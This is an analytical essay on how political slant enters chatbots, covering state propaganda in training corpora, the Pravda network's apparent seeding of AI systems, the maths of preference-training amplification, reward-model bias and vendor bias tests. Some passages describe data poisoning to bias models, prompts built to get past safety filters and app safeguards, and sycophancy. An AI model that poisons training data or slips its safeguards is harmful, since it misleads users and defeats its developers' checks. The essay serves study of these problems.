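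A model that already knows plenty of Chinese would probably change less. For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants compared translated pairs of answers without knowing which language each prompt had used. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom.

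People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write in English, which would explain part of the gap. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, and base their argument on all six studies together. The training experiment makes that argument persuasive, because scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news about the same events.

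China's propaganda officials deliberately slanted their articles, but they were writing for newspaper readers. Waight and colleagues think the influence on chatbots has so far been unintentional. So a chatbot can inherit a deliberate slant from its training text without the state or the vendor deliberately steering it.

The share of such text varies widely by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts pages from state-owned, state-funded or state-influenced outlets in the FineWeb collections. These outlets supply 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. In English, their share fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but the proportion of those pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to independent public broadcasters that began blocking crawlers.

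The 93% figure depends on applying 2025 labels to every year, and under those labels the US government's foreign broadcasters count as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rises steeply, from 33% to 82%.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be the first large attempt to deliberately bias chatbots. It consists of about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), publish nothing original and only repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Bergmanis and colleagues cite a count of more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network's main target was probably AI systems rather than human readers, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers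 write more cautiously of a "potential intent", and no document from the operators has confirmed that intent.

How well it works is in dispute. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard collected 450 answers by testing each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network promotes, with each claim presented in three ways, which UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, lists as innocent, leading and malign.

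A smaller audit in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On 22 April 2025, its researchers ran 13 prompts several times each on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four supported a false claim with a Pravda link. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

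The two percentages come from different mixtures of prompts, and neither is an estimate of what an ordinary user will see. The 416 answers are weaker evidence than they appear, since they come from only 13 questions. Vendors may also have tightened their defences in the weeks after NewsGuard's report.

The Harvard audit attributes the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, so a search finds only the propaganda. All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions on such subjects. This doesn't rule out grooming, because a network can create a data void by inventing a story about a secret laboratory. Reputable newspapers have no reason to write about a laboratory that doesn't exist. A Lawfare article treats accidental exposure and deliberate seeding as separate problems that both occur, which seems right.

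Later measurements suggest that Russian sources in general remain easy for chatbots to find. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. *SWARM* (2026) collected search results for twenty Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, and 15% of the pages it kept came from sites on a propaganda blocklist. But an answer can cite a source without endorsing it, and searches for propaganda narratives will return more propaganda than other searches do.

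These figures all concern pages that a chatbot or search engine looked up when it was asked a question. They don't show that the network has changed what any model learned in pretraining, which is what most of the alarm is about. Researchers could test that by asking the same questions with web search switched off, or by searching open corpora for the network's articles, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese scripts.

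If the American Sunlight Project is right about the motive, this is deliberate steering by outsiders, as with the fake local newspapers that ChatGPT cited. Vendors can defend against it with little effort by using blocklists like Tilde's, though copies of the same articles on other websites would get through.

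## Preference training: a slant that no single rater chose

A base model can argue for or against a higher minimum wage, depending on the text it is continuing. Preference training makes some of these answers far more likely than others when a user asks a question. Each rater judges one pair of answers at a time, so the chatbot can end up with a slant that no rater chose.

### From comparisons to scores

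Suppose the model writes two answers to the minimum-wage question: L, which supports a rise, and R, which opposes one. A group of raters read both, and 60% prefer L. The vendor trains the reward model to give each answer y a score, r(y), that predicts such choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(L preferred to R) = e^r(L) / (e^r(L) + e^r(R))

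Only the gap between the scores matters. A 60/40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

The gap doesn't show why the raters split. The reward model learns the same gap whether 60% of them firmly support a higher minimum wage and the rest firmly oppose it, or all of them are nearly indifferent and pick L six times in ten.

### How 60% becomes 98%

The vendor then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. If it trained for the score alone, any majority would win outright. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51/49 split, after which the highest-scoring strategy is to give the majority's answer every time. Such training would also encourage strange text that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. Vendors therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the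 reference model, which is the model as it stood before this step. A number called beta (β) sets the size of the penalty. The ideal result of this training gives each answer the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability in the reference model and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model writes L and R equally often and β is 0.1. Dividing the gap of 0.405 by β multiplies it by ten, which makes L about 58 times as likely as R (1.5 to the tenth power). The chatbot then gives L about 98% of the time.

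Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule, which is that training raises each side's share of the raters to the power 1/β. They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Starting from an even split in the reference model, the rule gives these results:

| Raters who prefer L | Chatbot gives L if β = 1 | if β = 0.1 | if β = 0.01 |
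|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Hiring more raters or building a better reward model would not prevent this amplification. Xiao and colleagues show that it remains even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority's view disappears from the answers.

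Real training usually falls short of the ideal result. Vendors can stop it early, as Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI does, but it still moves toward the same lopsided target. Chatbots can also write a third, balanced answer. If most raters prefer that one, the same arithmetic makes nearly every answer balanced.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar result for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Stronger training makes a trait more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers, and the shift is larger where the model was previously undecided. Amplification can also happen without further training, because some systems write several drafts and show the user the highest-scoring one. If half the drafts are L and L always scores slightly higher, picking the best of four drafts yields L 94% of the time.

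Chatbots give lopsided answers to many disputed questions. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) had nine models take sides on issues from a list of 107. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. Amplification would produce this pattern, but so could a one-sided corpus, and the test made the models choose a side. The answers did not all lean left. Every model except Claude Opus 4 consistently called Ronald Reagan an effective president.

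None of the raters in the 60/40 example asked for a chatbot that gives L 98% of the time. The vendor chose β, but probably with other subjects in mind. In one widely used collection of ratings, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. When 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, a chatbot that gives that answer 98% of the time is an improvement. But the same β also applies to questions about the minimum wage, where the 40% who disagree haven't made a mistake.

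### Other ways to combine the same ratings

Both teams propose training methods that reward variety, so that the chatbot's answers come closer to the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to decline as they increased variety further, and that a setting between standard training and matching the split exactly worked best.

Even if a chatbot's answers across all users matched the exact proportions of opinion, each user would still see only one side. Of every 100 users who asked about the minimum wage, for example, 60 would read that the government should raise it and 40 that it shouldn't.

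Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a definition of neutrality that would address this. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* explains that researchers ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly, even if it includes other views. They then choose the answer that reaches the highest level of approval from all sides at once.

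Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of left-wing raters and 40% of right-wing raters approve of answer L, while 70% of each group approve of a balanced answer. If 60% of the raters are left-wing, L has the higher overall approval, at 73% against 70%. Under the equal-approval rule, the balanced answer wins because only 40% of right-wing raters approve of L. The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the vendor's choice of rule decides which answer users see.

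The vendor would still have to decide who counts as a side. Most people would want opponents of a wage rise to have an equal say over answers about wages, but few would want the same for Moon-landing deniers when the topic is the space programme.

### Which way reward models lean

Amplification explains how a small majority becomes a large one, but not which side has the majority. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) scored left- and right-leaning statements with open-source reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, and every model leaned left. They then trained their own reward models on four truthfulness datasets, leaving out the explicitly political content they found in an audit. In 11 of 12 cases, the resulting model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

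So a reward model can lean left even when its raters judged hardly any political content. The left-leaning statements may have resembled the true statements in those datasets more than the right-leaning ones did, in style or substance. The lean may also have come from pretraining, because a reward model is usually a language model with extra training. All 12 reward models were versions of Pythia, a language model whose pretraining data contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents.

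Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give good evidence that values can pass from a base model to the reward model built from it. They built reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, using identical ratings and settings, and scored every word the models could produce as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while the Gemma ones favored words about relationships. In an earlier pair from another developer, also trained on the same ratings, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

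When Christian and colleagues trained a pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed. With about 100,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models largely disappeared, but reward models built from Qwen still differed from both. The experiment shows that values can survive preference training, but it doesn't show that a political lean does, because a preference for "Love" over "Freedom" is not a party position.

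*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a pattern that does not fit a simple left lean. It compared seven reward models' scores with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and they poorly matched people with more extreme political views. The method may partly explain this, because a reward model that gives similar scores to every option will match any group whose members disagree among themselves, whatever their views.

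Questionnaires given to finished chatbots usually find a left lean, which Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, link to the models' habit of adapting to whoever seems to be asking. If a questionnaire seems to come from a left-leaning researcher, agreeable answers will look left-wing. In that case, the raters rewarded agreement, and the political lean depends on who seems to be asking.

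### Who does the rating

The number of raters can be small. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that checked, among other things, how often they agreed with its researchers about sensitive text and which answers were better. This is a sensible check on quality, but it also favours applicants who share the researchers' assumptions.

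A vendor could instead recruit raters who match the population in age, region and party. This would be fairer to groups that 40 contractors leave out, but it wouldn't produce neutral answers. If the population split 60/40 on a question, the raters would too, and training would amplify the majority's preference as before. Raters also bring assumptions that their whole society shares. Perfectly representative American and British panels would judge the same answer about gun ownership or health insurance differently.

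### Seven models before and after post-training

If national assumptions enter through post-training, they should be weaker in base models. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this on seven base models and the chat versions that the same companies made from them. Four pairs came from Chinese companies, two from American ones and one from the French company Mistral.

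Bladon and Bent gave the models short accounts, in English, French or Chinese, of clashes between two countries, using 28 pairs of countries in all. In one account, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The models had to choose which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied which country was the aggressor, swapped the order of the names and also asked which country had acted less justifiably, so that a tendency to pick "A" would not look like a national preference.

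The results are in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and a positive number means a preference for China. In English, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 as a base model, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, to +2.91 as a chatbot, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly away.

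A system prompt instructing Qwen to give the most neutral answer possible reduced its lean but did not remove it. Its score on the main question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1.

Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. This is weaker evidence of bias towards the maker's country than it sounds, because only one of the four Chinese chatbots, Qwen, ended up clearly favouring China. Mistral's chatbot favoured France when tested in French but disfavoured it when tested in English.

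Seven models are also too few to establish a pattern. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. But GLM is one of the six, and its base version behaved so oddly that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some instruction training. Without GLM, the count is five of six and the coin-toss p-value rises to 0.22.

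The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and the forced choice may exaggerate what a user would notice. When Qwen could explain its reasoning before answering, its final choices favoured China and the other countries about equally, because it tended to choose option B whichever country that was. Its underlying probabilities still leaned towards China, but the lean had fallen to +0.84.

### Larger models and longer answers

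Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, avoided both limitations. They gave four larger chatbots 36,000 writing tasks each, such as a letter or a report outline, on 60 issues concerning the United States or China. Another model judged whether each text was for or against its subject. The American models generally wrote more favorably about the United States and the Chinese models about China, though the language of the request mattered slightly more than the model's country of origin.

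The difference was often small. On issues concerning China, 34% of the English texts from China's DeepSeek-V3 were mostly or entirely critical, compared with 33% from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On these tasks, at least, this version of DeepSeek did not always defend Beijing in English.

According to Flash's *Το ChatGPT και τα άλλα chatbots δεν είναι αμερόληπτα αλλά αναπαράγουν απόψεις*, a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* had 19 models each describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then rate how positive their own descriptions were. Western models more often gave positive descriptions of people associated with human rights and liberal values. Chinese models described figures associated with state stability more favourably and dissidents more harshly. American models also differed from one another, with Grok closer to conservative nationalism and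 Gemini to progressive and environmental values.

Grok and Gemini differ even though their training corpora are probably similar, since both companies are American and train on the English-language web. This suggests that a later step matters, but it doesn't show whether that step is preference training or another kind of post-training. The models also graded their own descriptions, so a slant in the grading could look like a slant in the writing.

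PsyPost headlined its report on Dolan's (2026) study *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, which is a fair summary of the correlation. But a chatbot can pick up its creators' ideologies without anyone having decided that it should.

### Why "the humans, not the data" does not establish intent

The title of Bladon and Bent's study blames people, but they acknowledge that their experiment, which compares two versions of a model, can't show what anyone wanted. A company may train its model to be helpful or to refuse the right number of requests, and change how the model judges countries as a side effect.

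The experiment can't show that raters were responsible either. Post-training includes preference training, worked examples of good answers, and separate safety training, and the companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell their effects apart. Some base models may also have already had national preferences that they could express in this test only after learning to answer questions.

Alibaba has a motive, since Chinese rules require acceptable answers about the country's political system and history. If the company had trained Qwen to defend China only on sensitive subjects, the lean should be strongest there. But it was almost identical for politically sensitive disputes, such as those over sovereignty (+3.10 on average), and more routine ones, such as those over trade and borders (+3.09). A general aim of favouring China would produce this pattern. Training on approved answers about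 a few subjects would also produce it, if the effect spread to the rest. The other three Chinese companies work under the same rules, and their models ended up near neutral or slightly against China, so the law alone doesn't explain Qwen's lean.

### How pretraining can still dominate

The formula for preference training shows how these results can be reconciled with the evidence that political leanings come mostly from the corpus and survive later training. The chatbot's odds of giving L rather than R are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the raters split evenly on a subject, the gap is zero and the multiplier is 1, so a 70/30 lean from the corpus remains 70/30. If 60% of raters prefer L and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 58. If the reference model gave L 30% of the time, the chatbot would then give it 96% of the time.

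The corpus should therefore have more influence where raters are divided or never see the subject, and preference training should have more where raters lean even slightly to one side. This would fit a chatbot whose answers on most policies resemble its corpus but whose answers about China resemble its maker's views. The two influences also overlap, because the reward model retains some of what it learned in its own pretraining, as Christian and colleagues found.

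The studies also measured different things, such as a model's familiarity with a party's speeches and its opinion about a border clash. Bladon and Bent suggest a good way to settle the matter, which is to run the same test on copies of a model from successive stages of training, such as those OLMo's developers publish. The lean should first appear in the copy from the stage that created it.

### Can a company intend what its raters jointly produce?

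Raters choose between answers, managers write the guidelines, an engineer sets β, and an executive approves the release. If the chatbot turns out to favour one side, each of them can truthfully say they never decided it should. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

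*AI's Epistemic Harm* describes models as showing bias that reflects their designers' preferences. That may be true of some products, but in preference training the designers' views are only one influence. The raters' views, the way the vendor combines them and the reward model's pretraining can each give the chatbot a slant its designers would not have chosen.

A company may intend something that none of its members intends. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can have judgements and goals of its own, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. Suppose three managers must decide whether to delay a chatbot's release. Ana thinks the chatbot is slanted and that a slant would justify a delay, so she votes to delay. Ben thinks it is slanted but that a slant wouldn't justify a delay. Carla thinks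 a slant would justify a delay but that this chatbot isn't slanted. Ben and Carla therefore vote against delaying. Two of the three managers believe the chatbot is slanted, and two believe a slant would justify a delay, yet the majority votes against one.

A company that wants to act consistently can't adopt the majority view on all three questions. It might decide based on the votes on the reasons and delay the chatbot, even though most of its managers voted against a delay. The delay would then be the company's deliberate act. By the same logic, a company could deliberately steer a chatbot even if most of its staff would rather it didn't.

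List and Pettit hold that a group agent needs some way of forming goals and acting on them. Raters who compare answers one pair at a time provide data but don't decide what the company wants. The resulting slant is like a traffic jam, which many drivers produce and none of them intends. It becomes the company's aim only if the company adopts it through its own decision-making, for example in a guideline, a training target or a decision at a release meeting.

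Some philosophers reject group minds and hold that only individual people have intentions. On their view, a slant is deliberate steering only if a particular person wanted it. Philosophers who accept group minds disagree with them about what a company is, but neither side treats the raters' combined choices as an intention.

The conditions for responsibility are easier to meet than those for intention. List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and has control over what it does. A vendor usually meets all three conditions. It can test the chatbot for a slant, change β, recruit different raters or combine their ratings differently, none of which a single rater can do. The problem of many hands therefore does little to excuse the company, though it may excuse individual employees.

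A vendor could also create such a slant on purpose by recruiting raters whose politics it knows, asking them only for "the better answer" and training the model on their combined choices. Nobody would have to write down a political instruction. This would still be deliberate steering, because whoever chose the raters did so to get the slant. The best evidence would be the recruitment criteria.

### Written guidelines as evidence of aim

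A small change in rater guidelines can greatly change a chatbot's answers, because training also amplifies the effect of guidelines. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a direct "yes" to a question about the minimum wage over an answer that gives both sides. The vendor then adds a line to its guidelines asking raters to prefer answers that present both sides of a policy dispute. If this leads 20% of all raters to switch, 60% now prefer the balanced answer. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each answer equally often, the chatbot goes from giving the balanced answer 2% of the time to 98%.

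When raters follow a guideline, their preferences also reflect a choice that somebody made and can be asked to defend. If the guideline had told them to prefer answers that support higher wages, it would be nearly as strong evidence of intent to steer as the same line in a system prompt, whereas a request for clear and direct answers doesn't show that intent.

Model specifications and constitutions state the aim more generally. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI with introducing explicit principles for what a model should and shouldn't say. In that method, a model compares answers against these principles, so some of the preferences come from a text that people can inspect. But the model that interprets the text has its own biases. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* also argues that models lack explicit norms for how they weigh evidence and form conclusions.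 A model could therefore give slanted answers because of which sources it treats as reliable, without breaking any rule about what it says.

In November 2025 Anthropic said that it trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which, as Fortune (2025) reports, means treating opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". This training deliberately shapes political answers, but its stated aim is to avoid favouring a side. If Claude still leaned to one side, the statement would be some evidence that Anthropic didn't want the lean, but weak evidence by itself, because a company that did want one would be unlikely to say so.

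Even sincere, general principles may favour one side. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the common goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless rest on norms that correlate strongly with left-leaning ones. If so, a vendor could produce a left lean just by training hard for harmlessness. But the effect depends heavily on how the guidelines define harm. A definition that lists insults to minorities but not insults to religious believers will push a chatbot differently from one that lists both. Whether the omission is deliberate steering depends on why the person who wrote the definition left believers out.

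Vendors that publish a specification don't necessarily publish the detailed instructions they give their raters. Those instructions would be better evidence of what the vendors rewarded, and the comparisons would be better still. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda set out to give models a left- or right-wing ideology through preference training, and did so without human raters. They had Llama 3 select posts from Truth Social, a conservative social network, or from left-wing Reddit forums. Llama then wrote a matching question for each post, with one answer to reward and one to reject.

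In one right-wing example, the question is how to make sure sources on geopolitical history are credible. The rewarded answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one on the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC. A single pair could be one rater's opinion, but thousands that reward the same side on every subject would be strong evidence that someone had designed the data to produce a slant.

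## Known skew: leaving it alone and correcting it

The first vendor in the minimum-wage example did not know that its chatbot had learned to answer "Yes" from the training corpus. If a tester sends the company that answer a month after release and the company does nothing, the chatbot will keep giving the same answer for the same reason, but the company can no longer claim it didn't know.

The large vendors have received many reports of skew in their chatbots. Before the 2024 presidential election, The Free Press asked four AI companies about chatbots that seemed to favour one side. OpenAI replied that it had instructed ChatGPT not to express preferences about candidates or issues, and two of the four companies didn't reply. In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth had more than 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' answers to political questions. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, reports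 in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer that year, and that even Democrats saw a left lean in almost all of them.

### What the vendors have measured themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to neutral to angry conservative. On immigration, the angry liberal asks about "racist border militarization" and the angry conservative wants the military to stop an invasion. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

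Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and angry ones a moderate amount. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones, so by October 2025 OpenAI knew that its models had a small, asymmetrical slant.

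OpenAI also graded a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, counted about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, 0.01% is roughly 250,000 answers a day. Most of ChatGPT's answers are about recipes, homework and code, and OpenAI didn't report what share of its sample was political, so the estimate doesn't show how often answers about politics are biased.

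Anthropic's test is slightly different and measures whether a model puts equal effort into answering requests from opposite political sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of such requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

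Anthropic used its own model to grade its own model, which invites suspicion, but other graders gave similar results. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The score for Llama 4 is the least certain. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on that model, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed polite replies that hadn't done what the user asked.

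The set-up may have helped Claude more than the grading did. Anthropic ran its own models with the latest Claude system prompt, which contains instructions on political balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. GPT-5 might have closed some of the gap if it had been given one, although Gemini still came first under the same conditions.

Anthropic has published bias results for each of its models since February 2025. Both companies were still promising political balance in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

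### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still take one side when a user asks a plain question. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested plain questions for the Washington Post. He put questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study to six models through their APIs, told them to answer in no more than 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. Business Today gives the full split for four of them:

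| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Grok's answers were close to the middle on average, but nearly three in four were one-sided. A user who asks it one question is likely to hear only one side. The same is true of a chatbot whose answers match the raters' 60/40 split exactly.

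All three American companies that replied to the Post disputed the results or their relevance. Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce them. An Anthropic spokesman said the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context.

The objection about length is strong. A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 with the Post's prompt and got much the same result as the Post. Without the 30-word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62%, and without any of the Post's instructions it fell to 34%. With the same changes, the share for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 38% to 17% and then to 9%.

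Some of the questions were also odd. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, and the Post counted "no" as the left-leaning answer, though many Republicans would also say no. The critic then kept only the 19 of 30 questions where at least 30% of each party's voters supported the answer assigned to their party. GPT-5.5, given no special instructions, gave left-only answers to those questions 16% of the time, and Claude never did.

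So "80%" is a poor description of what users see. ChatGPT's answers still lean left, though, and an answer can mention both sides while favoring one. On the same 19 questions, AI judges found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's. The Post's method would have scored many of those answers as balanced.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* raises the separate problem that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. Leaving out a false claim doesn't make a model one-sided in the relevant sense, because informed people don't disagree about it. But this can't explain all of the lean, since GPT-5.5 also endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college, questions that no scientific finding settles.

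### Does Gemini show that balance was feasible?

A chatbot can give two sides of an issue in 30 words. On the minimum wage, it could write: "Supporters say a higher minimum wage lifts pay for the poorest workers. Critics say some employers would cut jobs or hours. Economists disagree about how large each effect would be." Gemini gave similarly two-sided answers 93% of the time, under the same instructions as the others. A vendor therefore can't blame the word limit alone for one-sided answers, and since June 2026 it can't say that nobody knows how to build a model that does better.

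It is harder to infer that OpenAI could have matched Gemini with little effort and few drawbacks. Google hasn't explained how it got this result, and the method may have drawbacks. Gemini was the only model in the test to offer an argument for conquering territory, which was that conquest could strengthen the US economy. This suggests that Gemini generally tends to present two sides, which would be unhelpful on questions with only one good answer, so a vendor could reasonably decline to copy it.

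Prompting is an easier but partial fix. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that many models take a more neutral stance when a prompt asks for one, and that more users trust the result. Anthropic says its system prompt makes a substantial difference. But API users supply their own system prompts, as the Post did, so a vendor that wants balanced answers through the API has to train the model to give them.

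### "Name one candidate"

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked chatbots the same question through the API and through their consumer apps. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and added "Name one candidate. Don't hedge". Through the API, GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose.

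Forcing a model to choose exaggerates its lean. A model that slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would name the Democrat nearly every time, so the 97% figure measures how consistent the preference is but not how strong.

Parikh then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok, which had leaned Republican with search on, declined 27 times and chose three Democrats. Parikh concluded that GPT's Democratic lean is in its weights, while Grok's Republican lean comes from what it searches for and where. With search on, Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy more often than GPT did, and GPT looked up healthcare and abortion more often. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%.

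The sample is small, and Grok refused so often that the results reveal little about its weights. The researchers also couldn't access the bare model through the API. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, each request to Grok contained about 1,240 additional tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Those tokens could hold several paragraphs of instructions, perhaps about politics or perhaps only about how to use the search tool.

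OpenAI answered that the test "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT, since the app declines to recommend candidates. This is a fair reply to the headline figure, but it in effect concedes that OpenAI masks the lean in the app and leaves it in the model. Parikh says that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced much the same recommendations. He worries more that a preference in the weights will affect conversations where nobody asks which candidate to choose, for example by shaping which issues the chatbot treats as important.

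### Do Grok's answers on trans rights show intervention?

The Post found that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, although it leaned left on many other subjects. The Decoder notes that this position exactly matches Musk's public stance and infers that someone deliberately intervened, at least on certain topics. The inference is somewhat plausible because Grok was probably trained on much the same text as its competitors, so an unusual answer on one subject suggests the influence of something added after that training.

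But trans rights wasn't the only such subject. About ten of Grok's 30 answers, a third, were right-only. Suppose Musk's public view leans right on 20 of the 30 questions (an invented number). If Grok's ten right-only answers were spread across the questions at random, six or seven would match his view anyway, so picking out one match afterwards is very weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if Grok leaned right only where Musk feels strongly, but nobody has published that comparison.

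xAI could also have caused the match without aiming at it. In July 2025 Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering, apparently without instructions to do so, and heavy use of posts from X could push answers on this subject the same way. Other tests fit poorly with a chatbot built to copy its owner. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found Grok 4 to be left of centre and harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested.

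Change over time is better evidence. The conservative outlet PJ Media reported in *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) that on election day in November 2025, users posted screenshots in which Grok recommended voting for every Democrat on a Virginia ballot, and that some of them complained to Musk by name. Eleven months later, Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers in Convovo's test. The two tests used different models, races and requests, which may explain part of the reversal. Brookings also gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and looked for changes that followed the shift in Washington's politics. It found a noticeable change only in Grok.

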